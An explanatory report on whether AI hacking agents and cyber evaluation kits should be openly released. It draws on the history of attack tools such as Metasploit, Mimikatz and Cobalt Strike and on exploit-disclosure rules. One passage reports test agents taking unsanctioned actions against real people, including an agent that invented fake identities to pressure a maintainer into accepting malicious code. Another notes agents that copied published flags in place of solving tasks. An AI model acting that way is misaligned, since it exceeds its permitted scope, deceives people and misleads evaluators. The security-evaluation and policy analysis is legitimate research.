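# Open Release of AI Hacking Agents and Cyber Evaluation Tools

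## What an AI hacking agent and its test kit consist of

An AI hacking agent is a language model connected to ordinary software that lets it run programs and read their output, so it can decide what to try next. Security firms build such agents for penetration tests, which are authorised attacks on a system to find its weaknesses. Research groups and government institutes build them to measure how dangerous a new model would be if misused. Many of these developers publish their software so that others can check it and build on it.

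People in the field disagree about whether that software becomes a ready-made attack tool once anyone can download it. Some say it does, because it handles planning and tool use that used to take skill. This puts attacks within reach of people who could not have managed them before, and nobody can take the software back once it is released. Others say it hardly does, because attackers already have capable models, general coding agents and free hacking tools. In their view, a release adds little for attackers and a good deal for defenders, who need the same software to find their own weaknesses first. The dispute gained a concrete case in November 2026, when the FBI warned about the misuse of ARTEX, a framework built for security testing.

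Both answers depend on what a release actually contains, and on which pieces of it would work outside a test.

### From model to agent

A language model only produces text, so by itself it can describe how to break into a server but cannot act on the server. The scaffold is the software that lets it act, and it consists of the loop, prompts, memory, planning and tools. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) similarly distinguishes a model, which answers in one pass, from an agent, which gathers what it needs, acts, observes the result and adjusts.

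*Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) gives the loop in about a dozen lines. The model receives the task and proposes an action, such as listing the files in a folder. The scaffold runs the action and adds the action and its result to the memory, so that the next proposal can build on them. This repeats until an action solves the task or N rounds have passed. If the rounds run out, an outer loop empties the memory and starts a new attempt, up to k attempts. Wei and colleagues normally allowed 20 rounds and ran each task 12 times. *PACEbench* (2025), a test of practical hacking ability, uses the same cycle, with a step limit and five attempts per task.

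Retries can greatly raise an agent's chance of success. Wei and colleagues score agents by "pass@k", the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If c out of n recorded runs of a task succeeded, the estimate for that task is 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. For example, if an agent succeeded in 3 of 12 runs, its estimated chance of success is 25% with one attempt and 1 − 126/792, or about 84%, with five.

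An attacker gets those odds only when they can retry without penalty. Someone working on a copied file can start over as often as they like. But a live login page may lock the account after a few failures, and the attacker cannot reset it, so Wei and colleagues set k to 1 for such targets.

*A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025) describes scaffolds ranging from thin wrappers around the act-and-observe loop to systems with many tools, several models and human feedback. Some scaffolds divide the work between a planner and one or more executors. The scaffold also determines how much the agent may do alone. Shahriar and colleagues note that the same model may power either an assistant that waits for human approval or a fully autonomous agent.

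Inside the loop, the agent does the ordinary work of an intruder. It looks for a flaw in the target's software and then needs exploit code, a program that uses that specific flaw. A proof of concept is a version that only shows the flaw can be used. If the software's maker knows of the flaw, there is usually a fix, and the attack works only where owners have not installed it. A zero-day is a flaw the maker doesn't know about, so no fix exists.

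### The five parts of an evaluation kit

An evaluation kit supplies what is needed to test the agent. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, publishes a testing platform called Inspect. AISI's *Tutorial* includes a short example of a capture-the-flag (CTF) task, a hacking exercise that a player solves by finding a hidden string, the flag. The model gets an isolated Linux machine, a command line, Python, three attempts and up to 30 messages. The example has five parts: the task environment, the evaluation harness, the tool integrations, the agent and the scorer.

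The task environment is the target. It may be one machine with a planted weakness or a whole simulated network, which testers call a cyber range. AISI's *Inspect Cyber*, which announces a companion package, treats environments as the core of any cyber evaluation and mentions ranges that imitate company networks and critical national infrastructure. Environments are stand-ins for real systems, so they can't be used to attack one directly. But Wei and colleagues point out that an attacker who will get only one try at a live network has reason to improve the agent on practice targets first.

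The evaluation harness sets up the target, starts the agent, tracks its calls to the model, enforces the limits and has the result graded. Some of this code, such as the parts that run many agents side by side and log what each one did, would work as well in a real hacking campaign, but the code that builds a clean copy of the target before every attempt would be useless there.

Tool integrations are connectors that let a model run existing programs, such as network scanners. They need no changes to be used on real targets, because scanners and command lines work the same way on a hospital's server as on a practice machine.

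The agent can also act outside the test range, as happened in AISI's own tests. In July 2026, AISI ran a range challenge 122 times across several models, with open internet access and the developers' misuse filters switched off. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in 10 of those runs took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. One agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and invented fake identities to press the maintainer into approving it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm. Nobody had adapted these agents for use outside the range. The model mattered, though, as 17 of the 19 actions came from Anthropic's Mythos 5. Most of them were part of one sustained effort by a single agent, so the count is a poor guide to how often this would happen.

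The scorer decides whether the agent succeeded. In a CTF task, it checks the submitted answer against the known flag, which a well-designed kit keeps out of the agent's reach. For example, *CTFExplorer* (2026), a benchmark of web-hacking tasks, gives agents an interface for submitting findings but no access to the answers. The scorer's code is useless against a real company's network, which has no flag to check against. But an attacker hardly needs it because, as Wei and colleagues observe, the access or data gained in a break-in is itself proof of success.

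A release called a "benchmark" may include a working agent. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) note in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* that benchmarks often come with their own scaffold. A test kit can also contain hacking tasks and a scorer but no purpose-built hacking software. Inspect, for example, lets a tester use an off-the-shelf coding agent, such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex CLI, as the hacking agent.

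### Why testers want a strong agent

Testers build these kits to learn what a model could do for an attacker before an attacker finds out. This is why AISI's July test used permissive settings, and why the quality of the scaffold matters. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes the task as capability elicitation, which means finding the score a model reaches with about as much enhancement as a motivated bad actor would apply. If the tester's agent is worse than the one an attacker would build, the tester will underestimate the danger, and a developer may release the model with too few safeguards.

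Tests can understate a model's ability for mundane reasons. Kirgis and colleagues describe a team that raised performance on a cybersecurity test by 10% just by installing missing Python packages. They also describe AISI researchers who had been underestimating models because the score counted declining a task, or quietly stopping work on it, as a failure. A small budget of tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write, can also hide ability. AISI found that models solved around 8% of its narrow cyber tasks only with a budget of 10 million tokens or more. On two simulated networks, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, which AISI notes took no particular technical skill from the operator.

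Test scores can also overstate an agent's ability. In one evaluation, agents found published solutions online, including the flags, and copied them. Kirgis and colleagues want testers to read the logs because they can't tell from the pass rate alone whether an agent broke in or looked up the answer.

It is not settled how much a better scaffold helps. Shahriar and colleagues conclude that the offensive power of hacking agents comes from the scaffold, because the bare model often refuses the same task. AISI's *ReAct Agent*, the documentation for Inspect's standard loop, warns that hand-tuned agents can have surprising difficulty beating that plain loop across a varied set of tasks. These claims are compatible because the first compares a scaffold with none at all, while the second compares an elaborate scaffold with a simple one. Tuning has also sometimes produced large gains. Petrov and Volkov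 (2025), in *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation*, cite a set of CTF tasks on which five weeks of work raised the same model's success rate from at most 40% to 92%.

Deciding whether to publish is hard because the most accurate test needs the strongest agent the tester can build, and the agent is the part of the kit that works on real targets. According to DeepMind's paper, a model's score can always be improved further, so there is no natural point at which the tester can call the agent good enough.

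### What a release adds

A scaffold needs a model to drive it, and the kind of model affects who can intervene. A closed model runs under its developer's control, so the developer can watch for misuse and block a user. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model and run it. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) stresses that the developer cannot recall such a model after release and by default does not see how people use it. A scaffold's code is just as hard to recall, because other programmers may already hold a fork, an independent copy that they can keep and develop after the original author deletes the project.

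Because release is permanent, an estimate of a tool's marginal uplift is useful only if the publisher makes it beforehand. Marginal uplift is what an attacker can do with the tool beyond what the same attacker could do without it. What the attacker could do without the tool is the baseline, and the estimate can range from large to zero depending on the baseline chosen.

Petrov and Volkov report the results of two hacking competitions held in March 2025. One entrant was CAI, an open-source hacking framework that its makers had spent about 500 hours designing. Another was Claude Code, a general coding agent that Petrov and Volkov's colleagues at Palisade Research had simply prompted to solve CTF challenges. Each solved 19 of 20 challenges in the first competition. If an attacker with no tools and no skill would have solved none, CAI's uplift is 19 challenges for that attacker but zero for one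 who already has Claude Code.

The second competition was harder, with 62 challenges. CAI solved 20 and Claude Code 5, so the uplift is 20 against the first baseline and 15 against the second. About two thirds of the challenges required the agent to interact with an external machine, which Palisade had not designed its setup to do. Some of the 15-challenge gap may therefore reflect a missing connection that a competent attacker could add, though the results don't show how long that would take. The tie in the first competition is also hard to interpret, because a score of 19 out of 20 leaves almost no room for a better tool to score higher. Another entrant reached the same score after 17 hours of work on an agent.

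*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) favors the second kind of comparison and holds that a model that merely replicates cheap and accessible capabilities adds minimal risk. Kapoor and colleagues used similar reasoning in 2024, when they judged the marginal risk of open models for automated flaw-finding to be low. At the time, they knew of no malicious user who had succeeded at it, which may no longer be true.

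The objection is that this baseline shifts as new models are released. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* contrasts a "pre-AI" baseline, such as the technology of 2023, with a "post-AI" one that includes the most risk-enabling models already available. Compared with the post-AI baseline, every new model can look safe even as the combined risk grows to an unacceptable level. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) raises the same objection to safety frameworks that compare new models only with older ones. Developers also disagree on which baseline to use. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists human performance, earlier states of the world, a company's own previous model and competitors' models among those in use.

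The same drift can happen with hacking tools, since each new framework may add little to the one before it. In the example, the gain over having no AI tools measures how much AI tools as a whole have helped a novice, while the gain over a coding agent measures what one release changed. Only the second gain bears on whether withholding the tool would have stopped anybody.

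## Metasploit, Cobalt Strike and the long dispute over publishing attack tools

Long before AI agents existed, security testers argued over whether withholding offensive security tools (OSTs) stops attackers. OSTs are programs with attack abilities that are published or sold for security testing. The makers of the best-known OSTs released them on very different terms, from free download to sale after a check on the buyer. Their history is the longest record of what happens after working attack tools leave their makers' control.

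### From SATAN to Cobalt Strike

In April 1995, Dan Farmer and Wietse Venema released SATAN, the Security Administrator Tool for Analyzing Networks, as a free download. It checked the machines on a network for known weaknesses, such as carelessly configured file sharing, and explained each problem and how to fix it, but did not break in. An intruder could just as easily scan someone else's network and get the same list of weaknesses as its administrator. Some security staff expected a wave of break-ins, which never came, and defenders soon had free programs that detected SATAN scans.

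Metasploit is a tool for breaking into computers. HD Moore started it in 2003 as a free, open-source collection of exploit code in a common format. Until then, most exploits had circulated as separate programs, and users often had to repair one before it worked. In Metasploit, the user chooses an exploit and, separately, the code to run on the machine after the break-in, and the framework combines them. This let testers show a client a real break-in without writing exploit code, but intruders no longer had to write it either. The security company Rapid7 bought the project in 2009 and still gives away its core.

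Even groups that could afford their own tools used Metasploit. Turla, which Western governments link to Russian intelligence, used it for about two years to get its first foothold in a network. Paul Litvak, then a researcher at the Israeli security firm Intezer, told The Daily Swig (2020) that Metasploit appealed to Turla because, if an attempt failed, the group could withdraw and leave defenders only the traces of a program that anyone could have used.

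Mimikatz, by the French programmer Benjamin Delpy, extracts the passwords and other login secrets of people using a Windows machine that an intruder already controls, as SEC Consult describes. An administrator's login can then open many other machines. Delpy released the program in 2011 but at first kept its source code private. According to *Misconceptions Regarding "Offensive Security Tools"*, a December 2019 blog post in favour of open release, he published the code after intelligence services stole the tool from him at a conference in Russia.

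State hackers made Mimikatz a staple almost immediately, according to IBM's *When offensive security knowledge becomes AI training data*, by Patrick Fussell, who heads the company's attack simulations. The title of *Mimikatz in the Wild* (2019), by the security firm CrowdStrike, includes the tool's nickname, the "AK47 of Cyber". *Should there be restrictions on the release of hacking tools?* (scriptjunkie, 2019) lists arguments for open release, including that Mimikatz led Microsoft to build two protections for login secrets, the later of which is Credential Guard. Credential Guard arrived in 2015, at first only in some editions of Windows. Attackers had had Mimikatz since Delpy released it four years earlier.

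Raphael Mudge released Cobalt Strike in 2012 for red teams, testers who imitate a skilled intruder over days or weeks. The operator plants a small program called a beacon on a machine inside the network, then uses it to explore and send commands remotely. Software for this kind of remote control is called command and control. Unlike the other three tools, Cobalt Strike costs money, and buyers must pass a check. According to TechTarget, criminals have used cracked copies, with the licence controls removed, since its debut.

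By 2020 attackers were using Cobalt Strike, whose buyers are vetted, about as often as Metasploit, which is free. TechRadar's *Cybercriminals are turning security tools into a means of attack* reports that the security company Recorded Future found more than 10,000 command-and-control servers that year. Cobalt Strike ran on 1,441 of them and Metasploit on 1,122, more than any other tool family and together about a quarter of the total. The count is rough because authorised testers also run such servers and can be hard to tell apart from criminals.

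### The dispute of 2019 and 2020

In 2019 Andrew Thompson, who worked for the incident-response firm Mandiant, then part of FireEye, wrote a blog post against the unrestricted release of offensive security tools (OSTs). He thought it did more harm than good, and he cited his employer's records of real breaches. The dispute that followed lasted months, mostly on Twitter. Caudill (2020), in *Utilitarian Nightmare*, summarized the question as whether it is ethical to release tools that make it easy for attackers to use weaknesses they could not otherwise use. Much of the disagreement was about whether attackers could have used those weaknesses without the released tools.

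Thompson's side argued first that published attack tools save intruders money and work. A reliable tool takes skilled people months to build, and intruders have limited money and staff. Richard Bejtlich, a former chief security officer of Mandiant, wrote in *Security community tools help intruders* that defenders had spent a decade trying to make intrusions more expensive while testers paid the intruders' development costs. He had two further complaints. A program used by only one group is a clue to who broke in, while a public tool gives no such clue, as Turla knew. Also, the most capable groups are few and choose their targets, but once a tester publishes a technique that only they had, any criminal can use it against organisations those groups would have ignored.

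The publishers replied that able attackers would build their own tools. The researcher Amit Serper, quoted by the security newsletter writer Daniel Miessler, made this case for Empire, a free remote-control framework. If state hackers could not use Empire, he argued, they would create something defenders had never seen, as they often do anyway. On this view, defenders are better off facing a tool they can download, study and write detection rules for.

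daniel-infosec, in *Adding to the Dialogue*, a blog post on Thompson's side, called this the most valid objection and answered it in two parts. Criminals might well build replacements, but then they would have to pay for them, with money and people they could not use elsewhere. And facing familiar tools helps only organisations that can quickly turn published warnings into working alarms, which daniel-infosec doubted that even a quarter of them could do. That was a guess from experience, and the post called for a survey to settle it.

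Publishers also argued that releasing attack tools had benefits. A tester who can't use the tools that intruders use can't show a client what a real intrusion would look like. Small organisations that could never buy a private tool can check their systems with a free one, and newcomers can learn the trade on the same software. Bratus, Arce and colleagues had made a similar argument before the quarrel in *Why Offensive Security Needs Engineering Textbooks* (2014), which credited the practice of exploitation with much of what engineers know about making computers trustworthy. Publishers cited Mimikatz to argue that releases also improve defence. According to scriptjunkie's outline, software makers tend to shut off a whole class of attack only after someone has published a working demonstration of it.

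*Misconceptions* adds that a public tool saves an attacker development time, but security products can recognise the popular versions, so an intruder who uses one unchanged is more likely to get caught. Testers have the same problem. Outflank (2021), a Dutch testing firm, built a private toolkit because defensive software was flagging the public tools and even the commercial ones, then began selling it to other red teams.

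Private tools can also reach attackers. In December 2020 FireEye, Thompson's employer, disclosed that a state hacking group had stolen its private testing tools. Bassill's *FireEye and the red-team tools* records that the company published signatures so that other firms could detect the stolen tools. *Misconceptions* makes the same point with the Shadow Brokers, a group that published the US National Security Agency's hacking tools online. The post argues that this leak was beneficial because it led to fixes and gave careful organisations time to protect themselves before the WannaCry malware used one of the leaked exploits in 2017.

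That example supports Thompson's argument at least as well. WannaCry spread worldwide through machines whose owners had not installed a fix that Microsoft had published about two months earlier. A theft also gives fewer people access to the tools than publication does, if the thief keeps them. The group that stole FireEye's tools was capable and could presumably have managed without them, whereas an open release would have given the tools to people who could not.

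Miessler came closest to identifying where the two sides differed. He argued that a tool helps when the people it exposes can learn from it and change something. He would publish more tools in that case and consider controls where learning is impossible, either because the tool is too good or because nobody is there to learn. He cited a 2018 Gartner survey of 3,160 organisations that had a chief information officer, in which 35% had no cybersecurity staff. A bank with a security team gains from Mimikatz because the team can test for it, but a town hall without one only faces new attackers. Publishers mostly had organisations like the bank in mind and their critics those like the town hall, and nobody had compared the total benefit with the total harm.

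Some proposals fell between unrestricted release and secrecy. Bejtlich thought it pointless to ask testers to keep their work private, so he asked them to publish each new tool with instructions for detecting and blocking it. daniel-infosec suggested licensing certain tools, much as some drugs require a prescription while others are sold to anyone. Companies could also block releases themselves. *Open-Source Security Tools* (Houshmand, 2019) teaches students about Salesforce, which stopped its own testers from releasing Meatpistol, an attack tool they had built.

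Any rule would have faced two difficulties that scriptjunkie lists. Antivirus programs also need code that hides and evades, so banning such code would hurt defenders. Exempting every legitimate tester would create a group so large that it would include criminals too. Rules for releasing exploit code raise similar problems and have a longer history.

### What Litvak found in the malware

Litvak (2020), in *VB2020*, observed that neither side had much evidence and set out to supply some. ZDNet's *Malware gangs love open source offensive hacking tools* (2020) reports that his study covered 129 open-source tools. The Daily Swig reports 80 projects checked by matching code and another 29 script-based tools added from security firms' existing reports, for a total of 109. Neither account explains the difference.

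The matching relied on the recognisable traces that programmers leave when they copy code. Litvak compiled each project's source code into the instructions that a processor runs. Different compilers and settings turn the same source into different instructions, so he compiled each project in many configurations and collected the resulting patterns. *The OST map* describes his search for those patterns in a database of millions of malware samples. Researchers had already tied thousands of samples to particular hacking groups, so a match could link a group to a tool.

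This work found borrowed code that ordinary reports miss. Many OSTs are libraries, code that does nothing until a programmer builds it into a larger program. *Using YARA Rules to Turn Open Source Against Malware* (Litvak, 2020) explains that security firms seldom document such libraries because attackers usually strip out any identifying text, although the instructions in the code are harder to disguise.

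Attackers at every level turned out to use public tools, though they preferred some kinds to others.

| Kind of tool | What it does | Uptake among attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Memory injection libraries | Load code straight into a running program's memory | Among the most adopted, led by ReflectiveDllInjection and MemoryModule |
| Remote access tools | Control a machine from a distance | Among the most adopted, led by Empire, PowerSploit and Quasar |
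| Lateral movement tools | Spread from one machine to others | Mimikatz dominated |
| Tools against Windows' permission prompt | Gain administrator rights without the user's approval | UACME dominated, though Asian groups seemed to prefer Win7Elevate |
| Credential stealers | Collect stored passwords | Low, which Litvak put down to better products on criminal forums |

The last row partly supports the publishers. Criminals who had a good supplier of their own ignored the free tools, so withholding the tools would have made little difference there. But the row also shows that attackers choose whatever saves them the most effort, and for memory injection and remote access that was the testers' tools.

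Litvak sorted the attackers into three tiers by how they used the code. The lowest tier copied and pasted it with little understanding and often forgot to remove incriminating text. The middle tier, mostly criminals, understood the tools and adapted them. The most sophisticated, often but not always state groups, built the code into their own toolsets or used public frameworks sparingly. He also reviewed thousands of reports from security firms, dating back to 2015, and found that references to open-source OSTs rose steadily. He interpreted this as growing use, though the count could also have risen because firms published more reports or named tools more often.

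According to ZDNet, attackers rarely used free tools whose features required deeper understanding, even when the tools' offensive power was obvious. Litvak therefore advised authors to make their tools more complex on purpose or, failing that, to scatter odd values through the code so that defenders could recognise it. His example was Mimikatz, which can forge Windows login tickets and gives them a lifetime of ten years by default. Real tickets expire far sooner, so an alert defender can spot a fake.

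The advice on complexity rests on a correlation. Tools that are hard to understand may also be narrower, newer or less well known, and any of those would keep attackers away regardless of complexity. Making a tool harder to use also shuts out the students and small security teams whom publishers say they want to help. The barrier works only while the user has to understand the tool. Fussell writes that, six years earlier, a less experienced attacker had to read carefully, build a test lab and work through failures to use a published technique, which gave defenders time. He thinks AI models are removing that delay and expects testers to share their best work in private groups instead. An agent that can read a tool's documentation and correct its own mistakes would weaken Litvak's remedy most against the unskilled attackers it was meant to stop.

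Code matching can show that a group used a tool, but not how many victims the group had, what they lost, or whether the group would have succeeded with other code. Estimating this last effect, known as marginal uplift, requires a guess about what the group could have done without the tool, which is what the two sides originally disagreed about. Code matching also covers only malware that someone has caught, and it misses groups that rewrite borrowed code thoroughly enough.

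Hard data on the benefits to defenders was also missing, Litvak told The Daily Swig, and he called the ethics of publishing a hard question. He was most doubtful about remote access tools and command-and-control frameworks, because they pack everything an intruder needs into one product. His own project did find one benefit of publication, which is that defenders can identify attackers' programs by the published code they reuse. In June 2020, Intezer searched for programs that contained the MemoryModule library and found many samples from Lazarus, a North Korean hacking group, that almost no security product had detected. A hospital without a research team could not have made that search, although it might benefit once its antivirus supplier used the results.

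### Cobalt Strike and the limits of vetted sale

Vetting buyers lets a company sell an attack tool to testers, but it doesn't reliably keep the tool from criminals. Attackers who steal one copy and strip its controls can pass it on to people the seller would have turned away. Fortra, which bought Cobalt Strike in 2020, vets each customer and holds them to usage restrictions and export controls. *Misconceptions* reported in 2019 that the seller at the time refused some foreign buyers, but that most Cobalt Strike servers on the open internet were plainly running cracked copies, though it gave no count.

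Microsoft's *Stopping cybercriminals from abusing security tools* (2023) reports that ransomware gangs used cracked, usually older copies of Cobalt Strike to spread through victims' networks faster and deploy ransomware such as Conti and LockBit. Cracked copies were used in the attacks on the government of Costa Rica and Ireland's public health service, and by groups acting for Russia, China, Vietnam and Iran. Microsoft links ransomware families associated with cracked copies to more than 68 attacks on healthcare organisations in over 19 countries, but this figure does not show how many of those attacks would have failed without Cobalt Strike.

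On 31 March 2023 a federal court in New York allowed Microsoft, Fortra and Health-ISAC, which shares threat information among health organisations, to disrupt the servers behind the cracked copies of Cobalt Strike. They could notify internet providers and national computer emergency response teams, who would help take the servers offline and cut criminals off from infected machines. Errol Weiss of Health-ISAC says in Pallardy's *Microsoft Teams Up to Take Legal Action Against Cybercriminals* that the order also let the companies take over the internet addresses and domains. Pallardy expected this to strain criminal operations without stopping them.

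The case included copyright claims over the altered code, which Fortra could bring because it sold the software and had never permitted the copying. Moore and Delpy had given everyone permission to copy their programs, so they could bring no such claim against a criminal who merely downloaded one. An editor commenting in SANS's *Microsoft, Health-ISAC, and Fortra Aim to Thwart Misuse of Cobalt Strike* (2023) mentions another advantage, that criminals who rely on the same product to save money are easier to disrupt together.

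Police followed in July 2024 with Operation Morpheus, which ended a three-year investigation led by Britain's National Crime Agency with forces from six other countries. They flagged 690 internet addresses to providers in 27 countries, who took down 593. Fortra also reports that it and its partners seized more than 200 malicious domains. The average time between spotting an unauthorised copy and taking it down fell to under a week in the United States and under two weeks worldwide.

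In March 2025, nearly two years after the court order, Fortra announced that unauthorised copies of Cobalt Strike "observed in the wild" had fallen by 80% over two years. It gave no starting number and did not explain how it counted. Press reports then described the fall in copies as a fall in attacks. SecurityWeek's *Cobalt Strike Abuse Dropped 80% in Two Years* and The Record's *Malicious use of Cobalt Strike down 80% after crackdown, Fortra says* did so in their headlines, although The Record's text gives the figure correctly. ITPro's *This DeepSeek-powered pen testing tool could be a Cobalt Strike successor* went further and reported an 80% drop in daily malicious use.

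Fortra says that criminals now abuse Cobalt Strike far less often, and a large fall in cracked copies makes that likely. But attacks may have fallen by less than copies if the busiest gangs kept theirs, and some of the fall in observed copies may come from attackers hiding their servers better. The figure also covers only Cobalt Strike, and attackers who lost their cracked copies could move to Sliver, Mythic or Havoc, open-source frameworks that do much the same job and that anyone can download without being vetted.

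## Public exploit code and the rules for releasing it

Cobalt Strike and its open-source rivals work on almost any network, but exploit code often works only on certain versions of one program and becomes less useful as owners install the fix. Metasploit contains both kinds of software, so its framework stays useful while its older exploits lose value.

Exploit code loses value faster when hosting companies install patches for their customers than when each server owner has to do it. On 21 October 2026 the makers of PHP, the programming language behind about 70% of websites, fixed two critical flaws together called PHP2Shell. IPinfo's *Hosting Companies Patched PHP2Shell in Two Days. Most Cloud Servers Didn't* tracked 87,865 sites that did not yet show a fixed version the next day. On five networks where the hosting company updates PHP, 96% of these sites reported a fixed version two days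 after the release. On cloud servers at Amazon and three other providers, where owners install updates themselves, 13% did, rising to 23% after two weeks. The true shares may be somewhat higher, because some Linux distributions install a fix without changing the version number.

Rules for releasing exploit code mostly cover when to publish and how much. If a researcher waits a month, many system owners will have patched and the code will do less damage. The same delay would barely reduce a hacking framework's usefulness to an attacker.

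### What researchers publish, and when

Under full disclosure, whoever finds a flaw publishes everything about it at once, often with exploit code, whether or not a fix exists. Its supporters reason that attackers may already know of the flaw, in which case secrecy only keeps defenders from learning about it. They also expect publicity to force a fix from software makers who would ignore a private report. The drawback is that attackers learn of the flaw before owners can patch it.

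Coordinated disclosure tries to avoid that problem. The finder reports the flaw privately and agrees on a publication date with the software's maker, so that the fix comes out first. Companies that package or host the software often get advance notice under an embargo, an agreement to keep the flaw secret until that date. Akamai's *TLP Is Not a Suggestion* points out that the system isn't legally binding and works only because the participants want it to.

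Many finders set a deadline, usually 90 days, after which they will publish even if no fix is ready. Without one, a maker can put off the work indefinitely, even when the people involved mean well, as happened with PHP. According to the PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026), a developer under contract to the foundation found the first signs of one of the PHP2Shell flaws in 2024. Nobody then knew a practical way to exploit it. The security team could not agree on which of several imperfect fixes to ship, and the work stalled and restarted over months. The foundation, which has called the delay a structural failure, made the fix its top priority only on 11 August 2026, when outside researchers reported that attackers could use the flaw to take over servers.

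A deadline also allows for the chance that someone else will find the same flaw. OpenAI and the security firm Calif independently reported the PHP problem on the same day, and another security firm, Wiz, reported it 13 days later. All three reported it privately, but an attacker who found it would not have. PHP's developers needed 71 days from Calif's report to release a fix, so a shorter deadline might have meant publication with no fix. For that reason, Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* goes too far in saying that AI bug-hunting has made the usual 90-day window pointless. But the more people who can find a flaw, the less likely it is to stay secret for 71 days.

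A third practice is to release the fix first and hold back the technical description for days or weeks, which gives owners time to install the fix. The protection is limited because anyone can compare the old and new versions of a program to see what changed, and Fastly's *CVEs and Good Corporate Citizenship* says that attackers routinely do so within hours. A filter that blocks attacks across a large network has the same drawback, since attackers can send it different requests and work out what it detects from the ones it blocks.

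A researcher can publish only a proof of concept, such as code that crashes the program, and leave out the steps that would turn it into a break-in. Defenders can use it to check whether a machine is vulnerable and whether their alarms go off, but an attacker still has to write the missing steps. Malwarebytes' *ProxyLogon PoC becomes a game of whack a mole* (2021) reports that most researchers leave parts out on purpose, while others publish full exploits that people with little skill can run.

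Delaying details or releasing partial code works only if the missing part is slow or difficult to produce. Daniel Card, a security consultant quoted in ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders*, says AI already helps experts build working exploits faster, at least in the lab. He thinks making one work reliably on real servers is still hard because their owners set them up in so many different ways.

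### ProxyLogon and GitHub's policy

Researchers usually share exploit code on GitHub, a Microsoft-owned site that hosts much of the world's open-source software. GitHub therefore influences which exploits stay public, and its use of that power in March 2021 angered many researchers.

ProxyLogon was a set of four flaws in Microsoft Exchange, the email software that many organisations run on their own servers. Hafnium, a Chinese state-sponsored group, had been exploiting the flaws since January. Microsoft issued emergency fixes in early March. About a week later, on 10 March, the researcher Nguyen Jang posted a proof of concept on GitHub. GitHub took it down within hours.

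Attackers were already exploiting Microsoft Exchange servers widely when GitHub removed exploit code for them. Packet Storm's *Critics Fume After Github Removes Exploit Code For Exchange Vulnerabilities* reports that up to 100,000 servers were infected and that ten or more state-backed groups were involved. About 125,000 servers were still unpatched. In *Researcher Publishes Code to Exploit Microsoft Exchange Vulnerabilities on GitHub*, a GitHub spokesperson told Vice that exploit code has educational and research value, but that the company had to weigh this against the safety of everyone else. The spokesperson said GitHub removed the code because the flaw was recent and under active attack.

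Critics replied that the removal hurt defenders rather than attackers. Tenable's *GitHub's Role in, and Responsibility to, the Security Community* argues that defenders lost a chance to study the code and work out how to detect it, while attackers carried on and anyone determined to get the code could still find it. GitHub's ownership made matters worse, because the exploit targeted its parent company's product. CyberScoop's *GitHub removes researcher's Exchange Server exploit, sparking industry debate* describes an industry debate over when researchers should withhold exploits and how sites like GitHub should govern their users.

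Jang said that he had posted the code broken on purpose, and The Register called it "something short of an actual functioning exploit". According to the press reports that Malwarebytes cites, though, it needed only slight changes to work. It gave almost no extra help to Hafnium and the other state groups, who had already been breaking in for weeks. Criminals who could fix the code but not write it from scratch stood to gain more, since many servers were still vulnerable. Nobody measured how many such criminals there were, or how many of them the removal stopped.

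Mike Hanley, GitHub's chief security officer at the time, then asked for public comments on a draft of revised rules in *A call for feedback on our policies around exploits and malware* (2021). The draft separated actively harmful content from "at-rest" research code. GitHub announced the final version on 4 June in *Updates to our policies regarding exploits, malware, and vulnerability research* (2021) and conceded that some of the earlier wording could have seemed hostile to security research.

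GitHub's policy explicitly allows research into flaws, malware and exploits, including code useful for both defence and attack, and GitHub assumes that people who post such code mean well. The policy forbids using the site in direct support of unlawful attacks that cause technical harm, such as delivering malware to victims or managing command-and-control servers. Technical harm means downtime, denial of service, physical damage, data loss or the overuse of someone's resources. This list does not include spying, unless "data loss" covers data that an intruder has copied but not deleted.

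GitHub acts against dual-use code only in rare cases of very widespread abuse, when attackers in an ongoing campaign are fetching the code directly from its site. It usually responds by requiring visitors to log in to see the code. As a last resort it disables or removes the code, for example when someone has posted it as a gist, a short snippet that GitHub can't put behind a login. Restrictions are temporary where possible, and owners can appeal. GitHub says it does not aim to purge every copy. It treats npm, its registry of JavaScript packages, differently. Programs install code from npm automatically, so GitHub does not regard it as a place for research.

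Under these rules Jang's gist might well have stayed up. GitHub said in March that the flaw was new and under attack, but the policy's test is whether attackers are using GitHub itself to deliver the exploit. Most attackers don't need to, since they can download the code once and run it from their own machines. The policy mainly protects GitHub from becoming part of an attack and does little to stop attackers from getting exploit code. It has no separate rule for flaws in Microsoft's products. The same rules would apply to a framework, including any copy of ARTEX on the site.

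### Does publication speed up attacks?

It is hard to measure how much a proof of concept speeds up attacks, because researchers don't choose flaws at random. They tend to write exploit code for serious flaws in widely used software, which attackers also prefer. Those flaws would probably draw more attacks, and sooner, even if nobody published any code. Public code exists for only a minority of flaws. In 2020 researchers at CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates the disclosure of flaws, searched two large public collections of exploit code and found that about 4% of catalogued flaws had an exploit in either collection within a year. The true share is presumably higher, since the collections miss code posted elsewhere.

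Kenna Security, a firm that ranked flaws by risk, and the Cyentia Institute, a research company, compared the dates of exploit code, fixes and attacks for several hundred flaws that attackers had used in 2019. They concluded that attackers gain a head start when the code comes out before the fix. The sample leaves out published exploits that nobody used, so it can't show how often publication leads to attacks. The order of events can also mislead, because researchers sometimes publish early in response to attacks that have already started, as happened with ProxyLogon.

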